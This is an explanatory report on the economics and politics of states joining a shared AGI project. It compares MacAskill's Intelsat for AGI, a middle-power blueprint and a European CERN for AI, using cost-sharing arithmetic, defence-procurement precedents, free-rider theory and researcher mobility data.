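# Why a state might join a shared AGI project: cost, researchers and chip supply

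## What is a shared AGI project, and what else could a state do?

In a shared AGI project, several governments sponsor and jointly oversee the development of artificial general intelligence. Such projects have so far only been proposed. Some proposals put the United States at the centre and others leave it out, but all would require governments to contribute money and accept joint decisions about a technology that many would rather control themselves. Whether a government should agree depends on what it would get in return and what else it could do.

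Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill also requires the AI to do this work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability that exists at the time.

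Developers train and run AI models on compute, the processing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often count it in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Epoch AI figures reproduced in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about 1,079,000 units in October 2025, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7% of the American total.

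A training run is the single large computation that produces a model. Its size is usually measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running the finished model to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while the cost of printing rises with the number of readers, and each country can print its own copies. Countries therefore have much more to gain from sharing the cost of training than the cost of use. A developer also needs many runs, including experiments and failures, so staying at the frontier requires continued spending on training.

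### Three proposals

MacAskill calls his proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which he includes because their firms are essential to making advanced chips. Other states, including China, could join later.

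The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% together, which is under 2% each if they split it evenly. The project would reserve 10% for states in good standing, which are those that have agreed not to train frontier models and have not attacked members. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Votes would also be proportional to equity, except that companies could not vote. With its majority, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's introduction to this work, argues that most of the benefit comes from letting other countries influence a small number of decisions, and that the United States is more likely to accept this than a project in which every decision is put to a vote.

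Members would also ban frontier training outside the project, with some exceptions. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a member could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to check that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The project would aim to build AGI, and later superintelligence, with at least a temporary monopoly, so that the developers could slow down at dangerous moments and no single country would end up in control. MacAskill holds all this tentatively and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

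The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers" (more commonly called middle powers), countries with real AI talent, data and compute but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. The memo, whose 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves the exact membership open. It estimates that the infrastructure would cost tens of billions of dollars, and counts towards this more than €20 billion that the EU has already committed to supercomputers and AI data centres. Members could contribute money, compute, data or people, and would receive guaranteed access to the resulting models. The stated purpose is to produce competitive frontier models and so protect the members' sovereignty, economies and security. *Access is Not Safety*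 (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026), written by two people who worked on the memo, suggests starting with a small group of countries and expanding once the institutions work.

A third design, from Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025), is a European research institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The first members would be the EU and the wider European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, with funding mainly from the EU, member governments and private partners. Full members would vote and could use the models that require the tightest security, while partial members would pay less and take part in less sensitive work. The institution's mission would be trustworthy general-purpose AI, and at least a quarter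 of its staff and computing resources would go to fundamental research on making such systems reliable. The aim is for it to be able to work on the most advanced systems one day, but this is not required from the start.

Only MacAskill's proposal makes AGI the explicit goal. The other two count as shared AGI projects only if one assumes that improving general-purpose models leads to AGI. The proposals also compete for members. The United Kingdom, Canada and Germany could fit into any of the three, but if they joined Intelsat for AGI, they would need its approval to train a frontier model with anyone else.

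### The alternatives to joining

A state that wants frontier AI has other ways to get it. Abecassis and colleagues compare a partnership with three of them.

| Strategy | Does it reach the frontier? | Does it protect sovereignty? | Is it affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy closed models | Nearly: access comes some months late, and the supplier can restrict it | No: the supplier can refuse service or tighten the licence | Cheap at first, with lasting dependence |
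| Adopt open-weight models | No: more than six months behind, and the gap may widen | Partly: some foreign dependence remains | Cheap |
| Back a national champion | No: efforts are fragmented | Partly: the firm may need foreign owners | Expensive, since each country builds its own infrastructure |
| Join a partnership | Achievable with pooled resources and well-chosen research bets | Yes: members govern jointly and have guaranteed access | Members share the cost |

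A closed model, such as GPT or Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and the developer sells access to it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run it. A national champion is a domestic company that the government supports, such as Mistral in France.

The blueprint favours the last row, partnership, and calls it the only viable path to competitiveness, sovereignty and manageable cost together. That row is the blueprint's own addition, and the rest are adapted from a table in *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). The original table lists five strategies, one of which is to fund research consortia, with "CERN for AI" proposals as an example. *Airbus for AI* rates this kind of partnership well on sovereignty but badly on competitiveness, the question that matters most to the blueprint, because consortia have the wrong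 incentives for making a product and limited access to capital. It favours merging existing national labs and firms into a joint company that sells models. The blueprint's last row is also a forecast, while the first three describe things that governments already do, with results one can check.

Events since the blueprint appeared have tested the row on closed models. On 2 June 2026, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount, Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in critical software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Washington lifted the order on 1 July. A buyer could emphasise that the supplier's government can end access overnight, or that in this case it restored access in under three weeks.

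The case for open-weight models depends on how far behind they are, and the blueprint is not quite consistent about this. The table gives a lag of more than six months, but a later passage gives only three months for some open models in certain capabilities. The blueprint's stronger point is that security agencies will press developers to stop publishing open models once these approach the level at which they could help someone build a weapon.

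National champions have so far struggled to find customers. Tan and colleagues report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country, in July 2025. Some now look abroad to grow, as Canada's Cohere did in its deal with the German firm Aleph Alpha (Goldman 2026, *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*).

The table also leaves out two of the four approaches recommended in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026): specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, and aligning with a superpower. Aligning with a superpower may be the most tempting option for close American allies. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what an allied frontier project would take, Leicht (2026) doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because each depends on Washington for security and might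 do better with a bilateral deal. A government can also combine strategies, for example by buying closed models this year while negotiating over a partnership.

### When joining pays

Governments can persuade a state to join a project by offering inducements, which improve what it gets if it joins, or by making threats, which worsen what it gets if it stays out. MacAskill lists these inducements for the United States: other members would share the cost; their researchers would work on the project; the best American researchers would be more willing to join and accept strict security; the project would be first in line for chips and could persuade suppliers to expand; and extra checks and balances would make it harder for any one actor to gather too much power. Among the threats he lists, other countries could refuse to sell the United States chipmaking equipment, forbid their citizens to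 work on American projects, and close their markets to American AI.

Inducements can be hard to distinguish from threats. MacAskill's draft treaty counts the right to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership. That right is an inducement to a state that cannot get chips now. A state that already buys them freely gains only protection against losing them, so for that state the clause is closer to a threat.

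Both kinds of pressure fit into one test. Joining pays if

benefits − payments − lost freedom > outside option.

Benefits include access to the models, income, votes, chip supply and whatever the state saves by not building alone. They have to be expected values, because guaranteed access to a model that may arrive late is worth less than access to one that already works. Lost freedom covers everything the state is no longer allowed to do after joining, such as training its own frontier model. The outside option is the best the state can get without joining, minus the costs of that option.

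To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose a state values the benefits of membership at 10, would pay 3 and puts the loss of freedom at 2. Membership is then worth 5. If the best alternative is worth 4, the state should join. If a developer then publishes a much better open-weight model and the alternative rises to 6, the state should stay out, although the project hasn't changed. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on two variables, the speed of progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. When that gap is small, a state has less reason to pay for membership.

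A project's own rules can also improve what a state gets by staying out. Under Intelsat for AGI, a state in good standing would receive restricted access to the models and a share of the equity without investing. The project would divide half of the 10% reserve equally among such states, so if 190 qualified, each would get about 0.026% of the project from that half, plus an amount based on its population. The stake is small, but a government that never planned to train a frontier model would give up very little to get it. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to race or to steal the models. The same benefits also give small states less reason to pay for full membership.

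### Three kinds of state

The United States already has most of what a project would offer. Its companies make the most powerful models, and Abecassis and colleagues put the country's share of the world's AI compute at about 75%. It could instead carry on alone, through a government project or through private companies under regulation. Its choice depends mainly on whether what partners could add outweighs slower decisions and a larger number of people who might leak secrets.

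Supply-chain states are those whose firms make something nobody can produce advanced chips without. The Netherlands has ASML, which builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Japan, South Korea and Germany are also supply-chain states. MacAskill would make all of these states founding members except Taiwan, which he leaves out to improve the chances that China would join. Having something to trade strengthens these states' position in any project. It also improves their alternative to joining, since they could offer the same goods to Washington directly. Winter-Levy judges that such leverage is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable in the futures that are worst for middle powers.

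The third group consists of middle powers without a critical chip industry, such as Canada, Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They have researchers, money, electricity and sites for data centres, but so do other countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think Sweden could contribute low-carbon power and research talent, but they acknowledge that a partnership produces no chips and that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States. These states stand to lose the most if someone withdraws their access, and they have the least to bargain with to get it. They have not all responded in the same way. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. The United Kingdom did not sign a joint statement that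 20 countries and the EU issued that autumn calling for controls on frontier models.

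## How much would a state save by sharing the cost?

Countries that build a frontier model together can split its fixed cost (training, failed attempts and data preparation), but each still pays for its own use. Write F for the fixed cost, R for what one country spends on running the model, and n for the number of equal partners. A country that builds alone pays F + R. A partner pays F/n + R, so it saves F(1 − 1/n) however much it uses the model. For example, suppose F is $10 billion and R is $2 billion. A country then pays $12 billion alone and $4 billion as one of five partners, a saving of 67%. A country that spends $20 billion on running the model also saves $8 billion, but that is only 27% of what it would pay alone. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, and going from five to ten would save each country only another $1 billion.

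Abecassis and colleagues base their argument for pooling on this difference between training and use. They also propose pooling the cleaning and expert labelling of data, which companies in the leading countries each pay for separately.

Defence economists have long made the same argument about weapons. Hartley, in *The Economics of Smart Defense* (2013), counted eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO, from seven nations. A single type would have meant one development bill and a production run of more than 2,500 aircraft. *La coopération européenne en matière d'armement* (2018), a report by France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes, identifies shared development costs as the main financial gain from building arms together. *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe* also cites savings from producing in larger numbers. These matter less for an AI project,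 because copying a trained model costs almost nothing.

The Centre for Future Generations observed in early 2025 that progress was coming to depend more on reinforcement learning after the initial training, and on extra computation while the model is answering. This could weaken the argument for sharing the cost, because partners can split the one-off cost of reinforcement learning, but the extra computation adds a cost each time the model is used. The more capability comes from that computation, the smaller the share of the bill that pooling can reduce.

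### The cost of building alone

Published estimates measure different things. The cost of a run covers the wear on hardware and the electricity that go into training one model. The cost of a cluster is the price of the computing equipment in a data centre, which serves many runs over several years. A company's annual spending covers everything it builds in a year, including capacity for its customers. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading run and the leading cluster:

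| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Assumed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.48bn | $1.15bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn | 2.4 times a year |
| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn | 1.9 times a year |

The memo extrapolates both series from Epoch AI estimates for xAI models. The series for runs starts with the cost of training Grok 4, excluding salaries, and the series for clusters starts with the price of the hardware bought for Grok 3. The memo then applies each series' historical growth rate, from 2016–2024 for runs and 2019–2025 for clusters. It repeats Epoch's warning that the underlying method has significant limitations. If run costs tripled each year instead of growing by a factor of 2.4, the 2028 run would cost $13 billion, about twice the figure in the table.

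The memo also lists higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the memo's figure for that year. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield expected them to cost $1–10 billion by 2028, a range that includes the memo's estimate, and $10–100 billion by 2030. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and more than $1 trillion by 2030.

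In his note for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, based on the trend in compute. Extending the memo's trend to 2030 gives about $38 billion, so his figure is 26 times higher. To get from Grok 4 to a trillion-dollar run by 2030, costs would have to multiply by 4.6 each year. The memo's only forecasts that reach $1 trillion are for clusters. If MacAskill's figure is closer to the price of a cluster than to the cost of one run, much of the disagreement goes away.

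Company spending gives a rough check on these estimates. Abecassis and colleagues reported that American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). These totals don't show the price of one model, as they also cover serving customers and ordinary cloud computing. But the memo's $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of 2026 looks low beside them, since it is less than 1% of what the four companies planned to spend. A trillion-dollar run looks high, because it would take almost 17 months of their combined capital spending at the 2026 rate.

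The European proposal's €30–35 billion is a budget for a whole institution. The estimate comes from Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI* (2024), the predecessor of the Centre for Future Generations blueprint. Their central figure is €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €13bn | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5bn | A markup on the price of the chips |
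| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5bn | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5bn | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5bn | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1bn | Maintenance and administration |

The hardware and buildings come to €24.5 billion, spread over at most five sites. With five sites, each would cost about €5 billion, close to the memo's price for the leading cluster of 2026, although the memo leaves out buildings. Juijn and colleagues chose the number of chips to match the leading companies in 2026, so a government starting today would need more chips.

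One purchase would not be enough either. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years and says that the first €35 billion can't sustain the institution indefinitely. If the cost of the leading cluster keeps growing at the memo's rate of 1.9 times a year, the equipment needed to hold the same position three years later would cost almost seven times as much, or about €170 billion. A state building alone could plausibly reach the frontier once for tens of billions, but staying there until 2030 could cost several times that, and the forecasts differ too much to say how many times.

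### When sharing lowers the bill

Let C be what a state would spend if it built alone. In a joint project, the state pays a share of a total that may be larger than C, for two reasons. The partners may choose a bigger project, and working together may itself make the project more expensive. Joining therefore saves money only if

funding share × collaboration overhead × relative size < 1.

The funding share is the fraction of the joint project's cost that the state pays. Collaboration overhead is the factor by which a joint project costs more than the same project run by one state. Relative size is the ratio of the joint project's size to that of the project the state would otherwise have built, not counting overhead. If the product of the three is 0.6, the state pays 60% of what its own project would have cost, and if the product is 2, it pays twice that cost.

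The Eurofighter combat aircraft, which Britain developed with Germany, Italy and Spain, is an example. *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the figures. When the British government approved the programme, it estimated that joint development would cost 196% of the national alternative. Britain's share was 33%. If the two aircraft are treated as projects of the same size, Britain could expect to pay 0.33 × 1.96 × 1, or 0.65, of the cost of developing one alone. That is about a third less, although the four governments together would pay almost twice as much.

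A government could also meet the condition by making the joint project smaller, but this is risky if people use only the best models. Juijn and colleagues argue that a project too small to compete may produce almost nothing of value. As an example, they cite a programme in which 16 EU states share less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

### Why joint projects cost more

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want some of the work done at home. Fair return, often called *juste retour*, is the rule or custom that each member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what that member paid. It helps a minister defend the spending, protects jobs and lets the country keep or acquire technical skills. But contracts then don't always go to whoever could do the work most cheaply.

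Dividing the work among partner countries raises costs, according to the National Audit Office. Managers split the work into artificial packages so that every country gets a share. Countries also set up their own production lines and lose economies of scale. The office's consultants estimated that joint programmes achieve about half the economies of scale that national ones do. When a partner changes its order, the others have to renegotiate. Germany's decision to buy 98 fewer Tornado aircraft raised Britain's share of the work from 42.5% to 47.7%.

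Joint management also raises the cost. In a later report on the Eurofighter, now called Typhoon, the National Audit Office (2011) described the partners' joint arrangements as "complex and inefficient". Contractors from each nation had formed consortia that copied the governments' structure. Partners also want different things from the same equipment, and either spend time agreeing on one design or pay for national versions.

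Partners can reduce these costs by balancing contracts over many programmes instead of within each one, as the European arms agency OCCAR set out to do, or by appointing a single lead contractor. Neither is easy to achieve. The National Audit Office welcomed the OCCAR reform in 2001, but in June 2026 the French government's planning commission, HCSP (2026), was still calling for a looser return rule and for integrated groups or a single industrial lead.

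### The square-root rule

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total cost of a joint arms programme is to multiply the cost of a national programme by the square root of the number of partners. Two partners would together pay 1.41 times the cost of a national programme, and four would pay twice the cost. People who use the rule tend to treat it as established. At a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale, one speaker presented it to deputies as a law they would already know.

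There is no deeper theory behind the choice of a square root, so the rule is only as good as its fit to real programmes. The National Audit Office found five cases in which the British defence ministry had estimated the cost of both a joint programme and a national one. It does not mention the rule in comparing them, but the figures match it well:

| Programme | Partners | Estimated joint cost (national cost = 100) | Square-root rule |
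|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Merlin Mark 1 helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only five cases and all the figures are estimates from the time of approval. Nobody built the national alternatives, so nobody knows what they would have cost, as the auditors acknowledge. If the ministry's estimators used the square root to price the joint options, their estimates would match it even if actual costs did not.

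Evidence on overruns after approval is mixed. The National Audit Office attributed just 2% of a £1.3 billion net overrun on joint development programmes to co-operation, and concluded that the ministry had allowed for the extra cost in advance. The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites a 1999 review by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that cost overruns and delays were both 30% greater on transnational projects than on comparable national ones. The 30% is a relative difference, so if national projects ran 20% over budget, joint ones would run 26% over. That additional overrun would still come on top of the overhead that governments had planned for.

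Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that having more partners lengthens development, either in a small regression or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They had trouble getting good data and did not test cost, but their result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that every additional government slows a project down.

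If partners split the cost equally, the rule implies that each of n partners pays 1/√n of what it would pay alone. Four partners have an overhead of 2, so each pays a quarter of twice the solo cost, or 50% of it. Nine partners have an overhead of 3, so each pays a ninth of three times the solo cost, or 33%. Each new member therefore lowers the cost per partner but raises the total cost of the project.

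The square-root rule sets overhead at n to the power 0.5. The five British cases imply powers between 0.43 and 0.53, which would give nine partners an overhead of 2.6 to 3.2. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since no programme in the table has more than four partners.

It is also unclear how well the rule applies to AI projects, as opposed to aircraft. A large part of an AI budget goes on chips, which cost roughly the same whoever buys them. Chips account for 41% of the European budget. If a square-root overhead applied only to the other 59%, the overall factor would be 2.2 instead of 3 for nine partners, and 1.6 instead of 2 for four. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has run an AI project of this kind and measured its overhead.

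The location of data centres could become AI's version of fair return. Juijn and colleagues expect every participating government to want a computing site in its own country, and warn that this would waste public money, because chips working on the same training run have to exchange data at high speed. They want at most five campuses. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful that networks of data centres in different countries can share some of the work, though they acknowledge that concentrated compute performs somewhat better.

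Some features of MacAskill's design would add to the overhead of sharing, while others would limit it. The design would put half the data centres in the United States and distribute the rest among the other founders, give every founder's leadership access to a switch that can shut the centres down, and, if technically feasible, split the encrypted model among the founders. A state building AGI alone would not need to pay for these protections against partners. But the project would hire existing companies to develop the AI, and the United States could settle most questions without the others' agreement, which should make the overhead lower than in a project of nine equals.

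### What MacAskill's terms would cost

Under MacAskill's plan, founders would pay in proportion to their equity, which is 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight combined. The calculation below assumes that countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10% and that later members buy all of the remaining 23% at the founders' price. The holders of the other 90% would then fund the whole project.

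The United States would pay 52/90 of the cost, or about 58%. The other eight founders would together pay 15/90, or about 17%, an average of 2.1% each. MacAskill doesn't say how they would divide it, but Germany and New Zealand seem unlikely to pay equal shares. Later members would pay the remaining 26%.

If the project were the same size as the one the United States would have built alone, and had no overhead, Washington would save 42%. But MacAskill wants training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. The American bill exceeds the solo bill once the project is more than 90/52, or 1.73, times as large. The table shows the bill as a multiple of what the United States would have paid alone, at three assumed levels of overhead:

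| Relative size | No overhead | Overhead of 1.5 | Overhead of 3 (square-root rule for nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 3 times larger | 1.73 | 2.60 | 5.20 |
| 10 times larger | 5.78 | 8.67 | 17.33 |

Only the first two entries in the top row are savings. With the full square-root overhead, the United States would pay more than it would alone, even for a project of the same size. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the square-root rule fits equal partners better than a project with one dominant member, but any overhead above 1.73 would eliminate the saving.

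So for the United States, sharing the cost would make the project larger rather than reduce American spending. Other investors add 73 cents for every dollar the United States puts in. If it spent what it would have spent alone, the joint project could be 73% larger, provided that working together cost nothing extra. If it would have built the larger project anyway, partners would save it 42% of the cost before overhead. These figures don't show whether it needs their money. MacAskill gives cost-sharing more weight if American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. If they expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, he thinks they would accept much larger costs.

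The first run could be harder to finance than these averages suggest. MacAskill would sell the later members' equity in stages to pay for successive runs. If the founders had to fund the first run before any of that equity was sold, the United States would pay 52/67, or 78%, and the other founders an average of 2.8% each. The United States would then pay more than it would alone if the shared project were more than 1.29 times as large as the solo one, again before overhead.

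The amount depends on which cost estimate is right. Suppose the project's runs are 3 times larger than the biggest run that would otherwise happen in 2030, with no overhead and all the equity sold. If that biggest run would cost $1 trillion, as MacAskill estimates, the joint run would cost $3 trillion. The United States would pay $1.7 trillion and the other founders an average of $63 billion each. If it would cost $38 billion, as the extended blueprint trend suggests, the joint run would cost $115 billion, with the United States paying $66 billion and the others an average of $2.4 billion each. Many governments could afford $2.4 billion, but an average share of $63 billion for one run would be a much harder decision for New Zealand.

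The saving condition favors the smaller founders. Even with a project 10 times larger and an overhead of 3, an average founder would pay 0.021 × 3 × 10, or about 63%, of what a normal-sized frontier run would cost it alone. But this is a saving only for a state that would otherwise have paid for its own run. Most of the founders probably would not have, so for them the payment is new spending, and the relevant comparison is with the price of access to someone else's model.

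A small payment also buys few votes in a project where votes depend on equity, so a government may not want the cheapest membership. Governments have sometimes paid extra for more influence. According to the National Audit Office, Britain wanted 316 TRACER vehicles and the United States at least 1,000, yet Britain paid half the initial costs to keep an equal say. It paid about 10% of an early phase of the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which bought it only limited influence.

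### Could a state benefit without paying?

These calculations assume that every member pays its share, but each would rather the others paid, as long as the project went ahead. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained why large members of an alliance tend to pay a disproportionate share of the cost. If one ally's army deters an enemy, it protects the other allies too. Each ally therefore buys more defence only while the extra protection is worth the cost to itself. A large country has more to protect, so it buys a lot, which leaves its smaller allies fairly safe and with little reason to add much.

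In a hypothetical example, a project costs 100, a large state values it at 150, and four small allies value it at 30 each. The large state would build the project without help. If the benefits reach everyone, each ally gains 30 without paying and would gain less if it contributed. If the large state valued the project at only 80, it would not build alone, and the allies would have to contribute something to get it built. A government that makes clear it will build AGI whatever happens therefore gives others less reason to pay.

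The French military research institute IRSEM (2025) applied Olson and Zeckhauser's hypothesis to the EU for 1981–2002. It compared each country's share of total military spending with the country's gains from lasting peace in wealth, population growth and exports. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because, as Hartley points out, the American defence budget also pays for defending the United States and the Pacific, so it overstates what the United States spends on protecting Europe. American AI spending is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since companies build data centres to earn money from customers and would build many of them whether or not an ally contributed.

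The usual reply to the free-rider problem is that an AI project can exclude countries that don't pay. A nuclear deterrent covers all the allies, but a project that keeps its model on its own servers can choose which countries get access. Economists call this kind of arrangement a club. Hartley gives the example of golf and tennis clubs, which people join to use facilities they couldn't afford alone, and which only paying members can use. Fixed equity shares also reduce free-riding, because members agree on their payments in advance instead of each deciding how much to give.

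The reply works for access to the models and for profits, but not for everything a project is supposed to achieve. If a shared project lowers the risk of a catastrophe, or prevents any one country from dominating the rest, a state that paid nothing is safer too. That state can also use any open-weight models and research the project publishes. States that mainly want these benefits have an incentive to let others pay.

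The investors in MacAskill's plan also pay for the equity reserved for countries in good standing. They fund the whole project but own 90% of it, so each percentage point of equity costs them 11% more than it would without the reserve. The extra cost may be worth paying in return for those countries' restraint.

Excluding non-members also becomes harder to justify once the model exists. By then the project has paid for training, and it gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of running the model. A state that expects this can wait, let the founders take the risk that training fails, and buy access afterwards. Founders could discourage waiting by charging late entrants more for equity, and could raise the price several times if they sold it in stages.

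## Would a shared project recruit researchers that a national one could not?

A government that can afford chips and data centres also needs people who know how to train frontier models. Advocates of shared projects make four claims about recruiting them, two on behalf of the United States and two on behalf of middle powers.

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that researchers from other countries may become nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. He also thinks the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project, and that they would accept strict security rules more readily if other countries took part. Abecassis and colleagues argue that pooling would give middle powers the number of leading researchers they need to reach the frontier. They also expect many leading researchers now abroad to come home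 for a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose.

These benefits can't simply be added together, because the proposals compete for some of the same people. If a Canadian leaves a laboratory in California for a partnership of middle powers, the partnership gains a researcher and the United States loses one. The claims also depend on what would happen without a shared project. Companies build America's frontier models today, so researchers' reluctance to work for the government matters only if the government would otherwise take over development.

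### Where researchers come from and where they work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the broadest recent count, which covers people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. The group totals below are sums of the figures for individual countries.

| Countries | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 100% |
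| Germany | 48,520 | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 16% |
| Canada | 31,450 | 14% |
| The six other G7 countries | 152,700 | 69% |
| Seven of the eight other founders of Intelsat for AGI | 155,100 | 70% |
| Eleven possible first members of the European institution | 196,300 | 89% |

The last two totals are slightly low because the count leaves out New Zealand and several small European countries. Even so, middle powers are much closer to the United States in researchers than in compute. The six other G7 countries together have about 7% as much compute as the United States.

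But a count of 220,000 people is a poor guide to the few who could lead a frontier project. The Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China, took a narrower sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 59% of these researchers worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% at European ones. Of those at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India.

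China's share has grown since. In the Paulson Institute's 2022 sample, Chinese institutions employed 28% of the researchers and American institutions 42%. American institutions also came to depend more on people educated in China, who made up 38% of their top researchers by 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to data from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

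Companies rely on foreign researchers for their most ambitious projects. All 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants who had studied abroad, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The largest group of foreign researchers in American AI therefore comes from China, which none of the three proposals would include at the start.

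Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. About half of the total fall therefore came in the last year. The accompanying chart shows net flows, so some of the fall may come from people leaving, but Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. A middle-power project could hire people who would once have emigrated, which would be easier than persuading those already settled in America to move back.

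### What 87 in 100 means

According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that a group of middle powers might be home to a large proportion of leading researchers, or even a majority.

The sample was the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar on 25 October 2025. Researchers counted if they worked outside the United States and China or originally came from a country other than those two. A German who has worked in San Francisco for 15 years counts, as does an American employed in London and a Canadian who never left Toronto. Of these three, a project could bring only the German home, because the Canadian is already there and the American would have to stay abroad to join.

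The figure also includes many countries that would never join the partnership, because it covers every country except two. The list favours people whose papers have had years to collect citations, and it misses anyone who chose a different label. An engineer who led last year's largest training run but published nothing about it would probably not appear. Citation counts also don't show whether a researcher wants to move.

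The 2019 NeurIPS sample gives a rough idea of how the 87 might divide. About 30% of its researchers worked outside the United States and China. Another 25% worked in the United States but had taken their first degree in a third country (42% of the 59% at American institutions). Ignoring foreigners at Chinese institutions, these two groups are the people who met the blueprint's test, and they make up 55% of the sample. More than half of them already worked outside the two countries. Only the 25% could be called home from the United States, and researchers with European first degrees accounted for 6 or 7 percentage points of that.

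This makes the blueprint's conclusion look too strong. It doesn't show that 87 is wrong, because the two samples differ in age and selection, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. But even if all these expatriates returned, they would make up a quarter of the NeurIPS sample. To employ a majority, the partnership would have to hire nearly all of them and nearly everyone already working outside the two leading countries.

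### Would expatriates come home?

The best evidence on whether researchers return home comes from following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. On average, just over 2% left each year.

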